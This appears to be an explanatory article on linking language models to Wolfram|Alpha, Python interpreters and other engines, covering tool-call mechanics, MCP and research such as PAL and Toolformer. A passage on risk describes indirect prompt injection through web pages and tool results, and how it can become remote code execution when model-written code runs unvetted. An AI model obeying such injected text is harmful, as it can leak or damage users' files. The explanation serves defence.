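# Connecting language models to Wolfram|Alpha and other computational engines, and the risks of running unvetted model-written code

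## What is being connected, and why it creates a risk

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that continues text. A computational engine, such as Wolfram|Alpha or a Python interpreter, is software that returns an exact or numerical result for a formal query or program. Developers connect the two because models make mistakes in exact calculation that engines mostly avoid. The risk is that the model's text, which perhaps no person has read, now triggers actions in other software. How much harm this can do depends largely on what kind of text the engine accepts.

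### Why a language model miscalculates

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer one, or a few digits. It uses the whole conversation so far to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A 300-token answer takes 300 rounds, and no step checks whether a digit is correct. If the training text contained the answer many times, the likely continuation is usually right. To correctly answer a sum that nobody has written down, the model must have learned something that works like an addition procedure, and it must carry out that procedure in the order it writes.

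A model writes the leftmost digit of a sum first, but that digit can depend on the rightmost ones. For example, 12,345 + 87,654 is 99,999, while 12,346 + 87,654 is 100,000. People add from right to left, so they know each carry before they need it. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) lists this mismatch in order among the causes of bad arithmetic.

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google (2026) gave each of several models 100 additions of random numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits, and told it to write just the answer. Every model that worked without a code tool got much worse as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. In most wrong answers, the model either misaligned the two numbers by a few places before adding, or carried a 1 from a column that summed to 9 (or failed to carry from one that summed to 10). These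 two kinds of mistake account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

The shifts come partly from GPT-5's tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. It groups digits in threes from the left, so 12345 reaches the model as 123 and 45. GPT-5 was more accurate on numbers whose length is a multiple of three. The tokenizer can't be the only cause, since models that take digits one at a time misaligned numbers more often overall. The carrying errors look more random. If the model slips at each borderline column with probability p, and a sum has n such columns, the chance of a right answer is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 75-digit addition has about 15 borderline columns, so a slip rate of 1% would make about 14% of those sums wrong. Bie and colleagues found that this formula often fits the observed errors closely, though not for every model.

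Multiplication is worse. Number the digits of the two factors from the right, a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on for one and b₀, b₁, b₂ for the other. To get digit cₖ of the product:

- add up every product aᵢbⱼ for which i + j = k, and call the total sₖ;
- add the carry from the previous column, rₖ₋₁ (zero at the start);
- write down the last digit of the result as cₖ, and carry the rest, which is ⌊(sₖ + rₖ₋₁)/10⌋.

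In a product of two four-digit numbers, the middle digits depend on every digit of both factors. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a small model on such products in the ordinary way, and it got fewer than 1% right. It learned the digits near the two ends but never the middle ones, even though the team wrote the numbers lowest digit first, which is the easier order. A model with six times as many layers did no better. But when the team included worked steps in the training text and then gradually removed them, a model the same size as the first got 100% right. So the small model was large enough to carry out the procedure, but it didn't learn it through ordinary training.

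*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) goes further and argues that multiplication was never hard. In the layout that schoolchildren use, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters learned to multiply exactly, at up to 683 times the length it had trained on. On this view, the difficulty comes from giving a model numbers as a single line of text. The argument is a good one about multiplication, but it doesn't help much with a chatbot, because a chatbot's input is a line of text.

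What does help is letting the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got 97.8% of multiplications right to 15 significant digits with maximal reasoning and 14.2% with minimal reasoning. Standard deviations remained hard, at 34.4% even with maximal reasoning. The steps also cost something: in Ni's tests Gemini 3 used about 21 times as many tokens per request when it reasoned at length. (Some of Ni's accuracy scores look too low to be believed, such as 26.4% for Gemini 3 on simple word problems in its minimal setting, but a token count is hard to get wrong.)

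Figures like these date quickly, and newer models may well do better, but for some purposes that won't be enough. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) notes that at 99% accuracy, a set of 100 problems will contain one mistake on average. The user can't tell which answer is wrong without redoing the work.

Language models make similar errors with formulas and facts. In *Wolfram|Alpha as the Way to Bring Computational Knowledge Superpowers to ChatGPT*, an essay of 9 January 2023, Stephen Wolfram listed several wrong answers from ChatGPT. One was the integral of x² cos(2x), which takes two rounds of integration by parts, so a single dropped sign makes the answer wrong. Another was a set of livestock figures for Turkey that were more or less invented, though ChatGPT gave a relevant source. Wolfram founded the company that makes Wolfram|Alpha, so the essay is partly a sales pitch, but anyone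 can check the errors. A reader commented that the latest version of ChatGPT already ranked the countries of Central America correctly, which the version in the essay had not. Wolfram had already argued in the essay that developers would have to fix an almost endless number of such bugs one by one.

### The engines

Wolfram|Alpha, which Wolfram Research launched in 2009, takes a question in plain language and computes an answer from curated data and built-in algorithms. In an example from Fast Company Middle East, it gives the weather in Boston on 1 April 1982, with graphs of cloud cover and wind speed. It runs on Wolfram Language, a programming language with a very large library of mathematics and real-world data. People also use the language directly, in the program Mathematica.

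A computer algebra system, such as Mathematica or the free SageMath, can factor a polynomial or integrate a function and return an exact formula rather than a decimal. A Python interpreter runs programs written in Python, a general-purpose language. When a model writes the programs and gets their output back, developers call this setup a code interpreter.

Logic solvers take a list of constraints and either find values that satisfy all of them or report that no such values exist. Proof checkers, such as Lean, verify that each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the rules. They are the strictest of these engines because they reject any proof with a gap.

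### One question, from user to answer

The first example in Wolfram's essay is the distance from Chicago to Tokyo. ChatGPT gave a fluent answer with the wrong number. The model could have repeated the distance if it had appeared in the training text, but knowing the distances between many other cities doesn't supply this one. Calculating it requires looking up both cities' coordinates and applying a formula. Wolfram|Alpha does this by translating the question into a line of Wolfram Language and running it. Wolfram used a program to send the question to Wolfram|Alpha, then gave ChatGPT the question with the result appended. ChatGPT acknowledged the correction in its reply and gave the right distance when he asked again.

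In that exchange, Wolfram himself passed information between the model and Wolfram|Alpha. In a connected system, the host application does this. It is the ordinary software around the model, which reads the model's requests, carries them out and returns the results. The user types a question, and the host application passes it to the model with a description of the available tools. The model then writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and gives its arguments. In this case, the function is a Wolfram|Alpha query and the argument is "distance from Chicago to Tokyo". The host application recognises the format and sends the query over the network. Wolfram|Alpha computes the distance and returns it as text. The host application adds this text to the conversation and runs the model again, and the model writes a sentence that includes the number. A ChatGPT plug-in was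 doing all this automatically by March 2023.

The model only writes text and has no network connection of its own. The host application treats certain parts of that text as instructions and sends the query to the computational engine.

Errors can occur at each handover, and the model may not write the call at all. Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with a code tool. It usually added the numbers with a short Python script and did far better than the others, but it still made errors, sometimes because it skipped the tool and sometimes because it miscopied the tool's answer. The copying mistakes are interface failures, in which the engine computes correctly but the model makes an error in formulating the query or using the reply.

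Even a correct engine can give two answers to what seems like the same question. A reader of the essay noticed that it includes two distances between the same cities, 6,313 miles and 6,296.06 miles, both from Wolfram's own software. The essay doesn't explain the difference, but the two queries probably used slightly different points in the cities or a different shape for the Earth. The difference is under 0.3%, too small to matter to a traveller, but an engine is exact only about the formal query it receives, and choosing that query is a separate task.

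### Question, expression, program

A model can send an engine a question for a fixed service, an expression in a restricted language, or a program in a general-purpose language. With each option, the model can do more useful work than with the one before, but also more damage.

When a model sends a question to a service like Wolfram|Alpha, it writes only the question, and the company that runs the service has written the code that answers it. The model may word the question badly. In an example from Stephen Wolfram's *ChatGPT Gets Its “Wolfram Superpowers”!* (2023), the plug-in's first result for "How big is Mercury?" was about the wrong Mercury. The query can also reveal private information, because whatever the model puts in it leaves the user's machine. The model is also limited to what the service offers, so rephrasing a question won't help if Wolfram|Alpha has no data on the topic.

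A calculator is the simplest example of a restricted language. In one experiment in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), the model can write the word CALCULATOR, a colon and an arithmetic expression, and the surrounding program evaluates the expression. The calculator accepts numbers, exact fractions, parentheses and the four basic operators. The model can combine these into any sum, including ones no designer thought of, but it can't use the calculator to delete a file, because the language has no way to refer to one. The formula languages of logic solvers can express more, but the worst outcome is still usually a wrong answer or a search that runs for hours.

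This is safe only as long as the software enforces the restriction. A "calculator" that passes the model's text to a Python interpreter is a code interpreter.

A general programming language lets the model do nearly anything a programmer could, such as loop over a million cases, clean up a spreadsheet, or simulate a process and plot it. Wolfram described plain-language queries as easier for ChatGPT and Wolfram Language as more powerful. In *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 67.7% of a set of mathematics problems alone and 75.2% with SageMath. Users control SageMath with Python code, so a model with access to it is writing programs. Like Python, Wolfram Language has commands that read files and fetch web pages.

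Most of the features that make these tools useful also make them dangerous. A program that can open the user's spreadsheet can also open a file of passwords, and one that can download a dataset can also upload one. Even without an attacker or bad intent, a script can overwrite the wrong folder because of an ordinary bug, or keep running for too long. In the same tests, 22.6% of Opus 4.8's calls to SageMath hit the time limit. Unvetted execution means running code that no person or reliable check has approved beforehand.

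The scale ranks languages, but the risk also depends on what the program or tool can access and do. A Python program can do little harm on a computer with no network and no files worth reading, but a tool that accepts plain-language requests could do a lot of harm if it can pay invoices.

Outsiders can influence the model through the text it reads. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, and it is indirect when it arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result. This is possible because the host application feeds the user's question, the web page and the engine's reply to the model as one sequence of tokens, with no guarantee that the model will treat the page only as information. Wolfram could correct ChatGPT's answer by pasting in the right distance because the answer followed the pasted text. A reader of the essay pasted in a false correction,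 that the word "carpet" has three vowels, and ChatGPT apologised and added an "i".

If the model can also run programs, the risk is remote code execution, in which an outsider runs code of their choice on someone else's machine. An attacker normally has to find a programming error to do this. But if the host application is designed to run whatever Python the model writes, the attacker only has to influence what the model writes.

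The common precaution is to run the code in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, network addresses and resources a program can reach. These limits also block some useful work. For example, cutting off network access prevents a program from sending the password file to anyone, but also from looking up today's exchange rate.

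## Calling Wolfram|Alpha and Wolfram Language from a model

A language model can call Wolfram|Alpha only if the host application has given it a description of the tool. The Wolfram plug-in for ChatGPT, which Wolfram Research and OpenAI released in March 2023, is a good example because copies of its description are public.

### What the model reads

Each ChatGPT plug-in had a manifest, a file in which the developer described the plug-in once for users and once for the model. OpenAI put a compact description into a message hidden from users, according to documentation that a developer quoted in the forum thread *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?* The model could then call the plug-in whenever a question seemed relevant. According to Wolfram's *Q&A from April 17, 2023*, too, ChatGPT used the manifest to decide when and how to call the plug-in.

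ChatGPT didn't always call the Wolfram plug-in when it should have. When Stephen Wolfram entered a string of letters, ChatGPT guessed that it was a DNA sequence but didn't send it to the plug-in until he added "Use Wolfram".

The page *Wolfram ChatGPT Plugin* reproduces a version of the manifest that includes both of the plug-in's routes. The function `getWolframAlphaResults` takes a question in plain language, and `getWolframCloudResults` takes Wolfram Language code. Wolfram Research asked the model to prefer plain language unless there was code to run, and to write every request as `{"input": query}`.

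Most of the other instructions, more than twenty of them, seem to have been written in response to past mistakes. For example, the model should leave words like "books" and "dogs" out of its arithmetic, look up the formal name of a species or country rather than make one up, and break a long problem into equations and send them one at a time.

One instruction concerns a user who owes $9,000 on a credit card at 23% a year, pays $300 a month and wants to know how long the debt will last. The model should send only these three quantities, each with a short label. The standard formula for the number of payments is n = −ln(1 − rB/P) / ln(1 + r), where B is the balance, P the monthly payment and r the monthly interest rate, here 0.23/12. This gives a little over 45 months. The model doesn't need the formula, but it must label each number correctly.

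Wolfram Research put some of its instructions to ChatGPT in capitals, such as never to join words in a variable name with underscores. Stephen Wolfram admitted that ChatGPT still sometimes did the wrong thing. A tool description makes mistakes less likely but doesn't prevent them, so a developer who wants a firm limit has to build it into the host application or the engine.

### A plain-language query, step by step

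The plug-in sent plain-language questions to a version of Wolfram|Alpha for language models. Wolfram Research now offers developers a similar service called the LLM API. (An API is a set of requests that one program can send to another.) The example query in its documentation is "10 densest elemental metals".

To ask Wolfram|Alpha for the 10 densest elemental metals, the model writes the function's name and `{"input": "10 densest elemental metals"}`. The host application recognises the structure, extracts the query and builds a web request from it. In a community-written tool for Open WebUI, a chat interface that people can run on their own computers, this takes a few lines of Python. The code adds the developer's access key and a limit on the reply's length, encodes everything as a web address, sends the request and waits up to 120 seconds. It then returns the outcome, labelled as a success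 or an error.

Wolfram|Alpha's reply is plain text. It starts with the query and the engine's interpretation of it, in this case metallic elements ranked by mass density. It then lists the elements, from hassium at 41 g/cm³ down to iridium at 22.56 g/cm³, followed by links to images, several tables of other properties and a link to the same result on the website. The host application adds all of this to the conversation.

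Someone who asks for the densest metal probably wants osmium, but the list puts it ninth. According to the same reply, the first eight are artificial elements with half-lives of 13 hours at most. Nobody has made enough of any of them to weigh, so their densities must be theoretical estimates, but the reply doesn't label them that way. A model with some knowledge of chemistry could add the caveat. If it just repeats the list, the user gets a precise answer to a slightly different question from the one they probably meant.

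A reply can also leave out the answer. The LLM API returns at most 6,800 characters by default, though developers can change this limit. When the documentation shows the same query with a limit of 500 characters, the reply omits the list of densities but still includes a link to a picture of the periodic table and the fact that all ten metals are solid. The request has succeeded, but the model has to detect that the answer is missing, and it may instead supply densities from its training data.

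Images reach the model as links, which it can copy into its answer in a format that the chat window displays as pictures. Unless the host application also fetches the images for the model, the model has only links to the graphs it shows the user.

### Ambiguous and failed queries

The current service lets a model change how an ambiguous query, like the one about Mercury, is interpreted. In Wolfram Research's example, the reply to "properties of diamond" assumes the user means the mineral and lists nine other readings, including a geometric object, a surname and a glacier, each with its own code. To switch, the model resends the exact query with the code for the reading it wants. In its sample instructions for models, Wolfram Research recommends switching without explaining the first result, and asking the user if the choice is unclear.

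If Wolfram|Alpha can't interpret a query, it returns error 501, sometimes with suggestions for other queries. The same error can mean that Wolfram Research restricts the topic or has no data on it, in which case rewording won't help.

A misreading is harder to catch when the reply offers no alternatives. Another Wolfram Research service, the Context API, takes a user's message, generates up to five related queries by default and returns all the results together. In the documentation's example, a user asks how long a cheetah would take to round the bases in baseball. One query was for the cheetah's average speed, but Wolfram|Alpha read this as maximum speed and returned 75 miles per hour. Another query returned the distance, 360 feet. The other three queries were for a time and returned no results.

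Dividing the distance by the speed gives about 3.3 seconds. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the cheetah starts at top speed and doesn't slow down for the corners. The engine's interpretation includes the word "maximum", so a model that checks this line could catch the error.

The text of that reply also includes instructions for the model to use the information to help answer the question and to cite the links. These instructions are harmless, but they make prompt injection harder to deal with. A model that ignored every instruction in a tool result would be safer, but it would also ignore the ones Wolfram Research put there on purpose.

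### Sending code

With the code route, the model writes a program in Wolfram Language and the engine runs it. Wolfram Research prints a full example in the documentation for Agent One, a service that combines a language model with its engines. The user asks for the letters of the next message in reverse order, then sends "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious". This is awkward for a language model, which reads tokens rather than single letters. The model calls a tool named `wolfram_language_evaluator` with this code:

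`StringReverse["supercalifragilisticexpialidocious"]`

The engine correctly returns `"suoicodilaipxecitsiligarfilacrepus"`, but in the example as printed, this word appears only in a technical record attached to the answer. The user had asked for only the result, but the message to the user contains a link to the evaluation and no reversed word. Wolfram Research may have shortened the example. If not, the product's own documentation shows an interface failure.

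In a longer example from December 2025, Agent One was asked to graph the genome lengths of humans, horses and dogs. It gathered results from Wolfram|Alpha, then wrote code for a bar chart with the numbers 3.082, 2.367 and 2.445 hard-coded. The answer took 40 seconds, according to the time stamps.

Stephen Wolfram noticed the same habit in 2023. ChatGPT looked up beef production in Wolfram|Alpha, then copied the figures into its code for a map, when the code could have used the original query. He called this a slight pity, but it seems worse than that, because the map depends on the model copying every figure correctly, which Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't always do in Bie and colleagues' tests. Running the code again won't reveal a copying mistake, since the wrong number is part of the code.

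Wolfram|Alpha can handle messy wording, but Wolfram Language code has to be exactly right. The plug-in therefore let ChatGPT run draft code, read the error messages and try again. Stephen Wolfram sometimes saw it make several attempts, rewriting its code or switching between Wolfram|Alpha and Wolfram Language. He also warned users that ChatGPT might call functions that didn't exist.

Some failures are easy for the host application to miss. Wolfram Research's Computation API runs a piece of code and returns the result, with a default time limit of 60 seconds. In one example, the caller sets a limit of 10 seconds and sends code that only waits for 60. The engine stops and returns a message that the code exceeded the limit, but the reply also has the status code 200 and the field "success: true", because the web request worked. A host application that checks only the status code and that field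 will record the unfinished computation as a success.

Wolfram Research also told the model in the manifest that the code route could import data from any web address. OpenAI required developers to ask for user confirmation before POST requests, the type of web request programs normally use to send data. But that rule depends on the type of request, and a request carrying a harmful program can look like any other.

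Users can inspect the code. In 2023, they could click on a box marked "Used Wolfram" to see what ChatGPT had sent and received, and Agent One returns the same information with its answer. This record helps people who can read Wolfram Language find wrong answers, which is an advantage over getting a number from the model alone. But the engine has already run the code by the time users see it, so the record does little to stop unvetted execution.

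### The end of plug-ins, and MCP

OpenAI stopped new plug-in conversations on 19 March 2024 and let existing ones continue until 9 April, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a post on its developer forum. It replaced plug-ins with GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people set up for a particular purpose. Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* quotes OpenAI's claim that GPTs could do everything plug-ins had done. Wolfram Research released a Wolfram GPT.

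OpenAI is now phasing out GPTs as well. It introduced apps in 2025 and opened its app directory to outside developers that December (OpenAI, *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). Timms, whose company makes one of the products in the new Plugin Directory, reports in *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?* (2026) that it replaced the app directory on 9 July 2026. People with personal accounts can still use existing GPTs but can't create new ones (OpenAI, *Creating and editing GPTs*). For affected Enterprise customers, GPT creation ends on 26 October 2026 (OpenAI, *Plugins in ChatGPT*).

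ChatGPT has plugins again, but they are a different system from the original ones. A plugin is now a package that can contain written instructions for the model, connections to outside services, or both. Many of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting a model to outside tools and data through a host application.

The 2023 plug-ins worked only in ChatGPT, so a company that also wanted to reach Claude users had to build a second connection. With MCP, the company writes one program, called an MCP server, that any host application supporting the standard can connect to. OpenAI adopted MCP in 2025, according to Timms. Alpic, a company that works with MCP, says developers can put an existing server into a ChatGPT plugin without changing it.

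Drio's *ChatGPT Plugins vs Custom GPTs vs MCP Apps* outlines how a connection works. The host application and the server open a session and establish which features each supports. The host then sends tool calls in a standard message format, JSON-RPC 2.0. The model's part has hardly changed since 2023. Using a standard format doesn't make any particular request safe.

The server can also be a program on the user's own computer. OpenAI lets plugins include local MCP apps when people use ChatGPT's desktop version.

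### Computation-augmented generation

In *Making Wolfram Tech Available as a Foundation Tool for LLM Systems* (23 February 2026), Stephen Wolfram named the company's general approach computation-augmented generation (CAG). He contrasted it with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document collection for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the model's context. CAG instead adds results that an engine has just computed. Wolfram described it as an infinite extension of RAG, because an engine can produce content that no document contains.

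A retrieval system can supply the 123,456,789th prime number, for example, only if it appears in a document that the system can search. Wolfram|Alpha returns it as 2,543,568,463 in the Context API documentation, and could also return a neighbouring prime that no one has ever asked about.

For facts about the world, the difference is smaller. The Computation API's answer for the population of France, 66,438,822, comes from a database, so somebody had to put it there. It is still probably more reliable than a search for similar passages, because Wolfram Research's staff have curated the database and a formal query picks out the exact entry.

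One part of CAG is ordinary retrieval. Wolfram Research's Hints API searches the company's reference material for sample code that a model can imitate. The documentation shows three results for the request "Draw a pentagram", and only one of them is about pentagrams.

CAG also covers two ways of starting a computation. The model can write a tool call, as it did with the 2023 plug-in. Alternatively, the host application can send the user's message to the Context API before the model runs and include the results in the model's input. The second method avoids the DNA problem, in which the model has a suitable tool and doesn't use it. However, the generated queries may be poor, as three of the five in the cheetah example were.

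Wolfram Research advertises accurate results that are free from hallucinations (things a model makes up). This is plausible for the steps the engine carries out, but it can't be true of the whole system, because the interface between the model and the engine can still fail. The company's own examples include a misread query and a reply that omits the answer. Stephen Wolfram was more careful in 2023, when he advised users to always check what ChatGPT sent to the plug-in and what came back.

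### Who runs the computation

Wolfram Research's products differ mainly in where the engine runs and whether it keeps its state, such as stored variables, from one call to the next. If a model loads measurements into a variable named `data`, an engine that keeps its state can plot `data` in the next call. Otherwise, the model has to resend the loading step with every request that uses `data`. The table shows the options on the company's product pages in October 2026.

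| Route | Who runs the computation | Does state persist? |
|---|---|---|
| Local MCP | The user, with Wolfram software on their own computer | Yes, within a session |
| Cloud MCP | Wolfram Research | No, single requests only |
| Enterprise MCP, local version | The customer, on desktop computers | Yes |
| Enterprise MCP, cloud version | The customer, on its own premises or with outside hosting | Not among the listed features |
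| Agent One API | Wolfram Research, which also supplies the model | The caller resends the conversation each time |
| Component APIs | Wolfram Research | Separate requests, with no session setting |

According to Stephen Wolfram's announcement, customers can also run all of the technology on their own premises. Developers who want to control each step can use the separate component APIs, which include the Context, Computation and Hints APIs. The Computation API lets a developer choose the number in a result's label, such as `Out[50]`, without changing anything else.

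Cloud MCP is free and needs no installation. Wolfram Research recommends it for chat programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. It can't upload or download files, and it doesn't keep a session in the engine, even though MCP keeps one open for the connection. It therefore suits a single integral or a population figure but is clumsy for a long analysis.

The routes also differ in how much of a conversation Wolfram Research receives. With the MCP products, it receives only the queries that the model writes, according to the company. With Agent One, the developer sends the whole conversation to Wolfram Research, because the company also runs the model. The Context API can also take a whole conversation.

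Wolfram Research advertises that its enterprise versions keep all data inside the organisation. That may be true of the computation, but the engine's results go back to the model. If the model runs on another company's servers, any data in those results goes there too.

Local MCP offers individual users the most. It works without an internet connection, keeps state between calls and can open files on the user's computer. Wolfram Research recommends it for use with coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor. It requires a licensed copy of Wolfram Engine, Wolfram|One or Mathematica. It lets the model run Wolfram Language programs on the computer that holds the user's files.

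## Writing programs for interpreters, solvers and proof checkers

When a model writes a program instead of sending a question to a service like Wolfram|Alpha, the model supplies the method and the engine only carries it out. This lets the model solve problems that no service was built to handle, including some ordinary ones.

### Two bank accounts

In *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*, Davis and Aaronson (2023) tested GPT-4 on 105 science and maths problems they had written. In one of them, Joe and Jim each open a bank account on 1 January 2000. Joe starts with $1,000, earns 5% interest every 31 December and adds $500 every 1 January. Jim starts with $900, earns 10% and adds nothing. The task is to work out when Jim will have more money than Joe.

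A short Python program can follow the two accounts year by year:

```python
joe, jim, year = 1000, 900, 2000
while True:
    joe = joe * 1.05        # interest on 31 December
    jim = jim * 1.10
    if jim > joe:
        break
    joe = joe + 500         # deposit on 1 January
    year = year + 1
print(year, round(joe, 2), round(jim, 2))
```

It prints 2052, 135524.44 and 140622.5, so Jim overtakes Joe with the 53rd interest payment, on 31 December 2052.

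Algebra gives the same answer. After n interest payments, Jim has 900·1.1ⁿ. Let Jₙ be Joe's balance just after the deposit that follows the nth payment. Then Jₙ = 1.05·Jₙ₋₁ + 500. Adding 10,000 to both sides gives Jₙ + 10,000 = 1.05·(Jₙ₋₁ + 10,000). Since J₀ + 10,000 = 11,000, Joe's balance is Jₙ = 11,000·1.05ⁿ − 10,000. On 31 December, the day before the deposit, he has $500 less.

| Interest payment | Joe, 31 December | Joe, 1 January | Jim |
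|---|---|---|---|
| 52nd (2051) | $128,570.89 | $129,070.89 | $127,838.64 |
| 53rd (2052) | $135,524.44 | $136,024.44 | $140,622.50 |

Ordinary algebra can't solve 900·1.1ⁿ = 11,000·1.05ⁿ − 10,000 for n, so n has to be found by trying values. A model could send the equation to Wolfram|Alpha, but it would have to derive the equation first and then round a fractional n up to the next payment. To write the loop, it only has to restate the rules in the right order.

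The order of the deposit and the interest matters. Davis and Aaronson's own loop adds Joe's deposit in the same step as the interest, so it stops on 1 January 2053 and prints 2053. They give 2053 as the answer, with the exact date, 31 December 2052, in brackets.

GPT-4 wrote a loop and got the answer right with the Wolfram plug-in, but with Code Interpreter, OpenAI's Python tool, it worked through the years in text without running any code and got the answer wrong. One problem isn't enough to judge which tool is better, but it shows that an interpreter doesn't help if the model doesn't use it. Davis (2024), in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, later gave the problem to o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models. The model made an off-by-one error, though Davis still counted the answer as right.

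### The founding methods

Researchers published four of the methods behind today's systems between May 2022 and February 2023.

The first design, MRKL (pronounced "miracle"), came from the company AI21 Labs and was closer to sending a question than to writing a program. In *MRKL Systems*, Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022) described a router, a specialised neural network that reads each input and sends it to one of several modules, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a database. If none fits, the input goes to a general language model.

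A calculator needs an operation and some numbers, but a person might write "I lost one ball" instead of "subtract 1". Researchers therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to extract the operation and the numbers from text. After training only on one-digit additions, the model and calculator together got every test addition right, up to nine digits. Without a calculator, GPT-3 got 80.4% of three-digit additions and 9.3% of five-digit additions right.

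The calculator did the arithmetic, so all of the system's errors came from the model passing it the wrong operation or the wrong numbers. These errors became common when the test questions differed from the training questions in other ways. A model trained on numerals got only 15.6% right when the test spelled the numbers out as words, and models trained on addition got about 48% of divisions right.

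In *PAL* (short for program-aided language models), Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had the model write a whole program. Their prompt starts with a few worked examples. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The solution sets `tennis_balls = 5` and `bought_balls = 2 * 3` and adds the two, but never states the total. A new question follows the examples, and Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, writes a program in the same style. Python runs the program once, and the output is the answer.

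The team compared this with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the same model writes out its steps and does the arithmetic in text. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the programs got 72.0% right and the text solutions 65.6%. When the team replaced one number in each problem with a random one of up to seven digits, accuracy fell to 23.1% for the text solutions and 61.2% for the programs. In 16 of 25 cases the team examined, the written reasoning was nearly identical with small and large numbers, so most of the drop came from the arithmetic.

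Python handles seven-digit numbers as reliably as one-digit ones, though, so arithmetic errors can't explain why the programs also lost 11 points. Either Codex wrote worse programs when the numbers looked strange, or some of the reference answers to the altered problems are wrong. The programs' advantage over text on the original problems also shrank, to 80.4% against 78.0%, when the team sampled 40 solutions to each problem and took the most common answer.

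Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) proposed nearly the same method in the same month, in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. They argued that working in text is especially bad for repeated calculations. If a model gets each addition right 90% of the time, it will get 50 in a row right about 0.5% of the time. The bank problem takes 158 operations (106 interest calculations and 52 deposits), so even a model that was right 99% of the time would get them all right only about once in five attempts. A program can do the repetition in a few lines, however many years it covers.

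Codex answered an average of 68.9% of questions correctly across seven sets of maths and finance questions when it wrote its solutions as programs, and 56.7% when it wrote them as text. Chen and colleagues also tried correcting the arithmetic in the text solutions with a calculator, but this raised the GSM8K score only from 63.1% to 65.4%, compared with 71.6% for programs. They attributed the small gain to the calculator's rigid method of finding calculations in the text, which could miss many of them. Programs avoid this problem because their calculations don't have to be extracted from text.

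The way the model wrote the program also affected its accuracy. When Codex had to put the whole solution into one equation, its GSM8K score fell to 45.8%. When the variables were named a, b and c instead of given descriptive names, it fell to 60.2%. Variable names don't change how Python runs the program, so descriptive names must help the model keep track of the problem.

The team examined 198 failures on questions about financial tables and text. The program used a wrong value in 47% of them, wrong logic in 33%, and both in 15%. The team thought the answers in the other 5% were right. Python can't detect wrong values or wrong logic of this kind, because a program that subtracts the wrong year's revenue is still valid.

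Chen and colleagues also warned that model-written code could do damage, such as deleting a folder, so they stopped the programs from importing any modules beyond a fixed set. This worked well enough for maths questions, but they expected it might get in the way of other tasks.

All three of these systems needed a person to set up the tool for a particular kind of question. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, wanted the model to learn when to call a tool, without people labelling thousands of examples. Their method has four steps:

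1. A language model reads ordinary web text and inserts tool calls where they might be useful, after seeing a few examples.
2. Software runs every call and records the result.
3. A filter keeps only the calls whose results make the following words easier to predict.
4. The team trains the model further on the text with the remaining calls in it.

The filter uses the model's own prediction errors. For a call at position i in a text x₁, x₂, …, the loss is

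Lᵢ(z) = −Σⱼ₌ᵢ wⱼ₋ᵢ · log p(xⱼ | z, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁),

where z is whatever the software puts in front of the text. The weights w fall to zero after five tokens, so a call has to help with the words right after it. The software computes the loss with nothing in front, with the call alone, and with the call and its result. It keeps the call only if the third loss is lower than the smaller of the other two by at least a set threshold.

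For example, one text gives temperatures of 735 K and 499 K and states that Venus is 1.47 times hotter than it should be. A calculator call for 735/499 lowered the loss by 1.59. In a medical text about "85 patients (23%)", the model generated a call to divide 85 by 23. The result, 3.70, was useless, and the call scored −0.02.

The trained model was a version of GPT-J, with 6.7 billion parameters. On ASDiv, a set of maths word problems, it got 40.4% right, compared with 14.8% with its tool calls disabled and 14.0% for GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger. It used the calculator on 97.9% of problems across three maths sets, partly because the software started a call whenever the token that opens one was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, even if it wasn't the most likely.

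Toolformer couldn't use one tool's output as another's input, because its training data contained no examples of this. It also made at most one tool call per question in these tests. So it could have calculated one year's interest for Joe, but not 53 years of interest, where each year's amount depends on the year before.

### A code interpreter session

In the PAL experiments, Python ran only after the model had finished writing. Today's systems run code partway through an answer, an approach called tool-integrated reasoning. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a series of turns. The model writes some reasoning and a block of code, and the interpreter runs the code and returns its output. The model then writes more text and code, based on the problem and everything that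 came before, until it reaches an answer. The main advantage over a single run is that the model can change its plan when it reads a result.

Suppose Joe uploads a spreadsheet of his real deposits and asks when Jim will overtake him. The host application copies the file into a folder that the interpreter can read, usually inside a sandbox. The model hasn't seen the contents yet, so its first block of code opens the file with pandas, a Python library for tables, and prints the first few rows. The next block tries to read a column named "Deposit", but the bank called it "Paid in". Python stops with an error message that gives the line and the missing name, and the model corrects the name and runs the block again.

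Error messages only help when code fails. If the model had picked the withdrawals column, the program would have run normally and produced a date.

In many systems, variables also keep their values from one block to the next. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) built such an environment for *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, modelling it on Jupyter, a program in which people run code in pieces. The model can load a large file once and use it in every later block.

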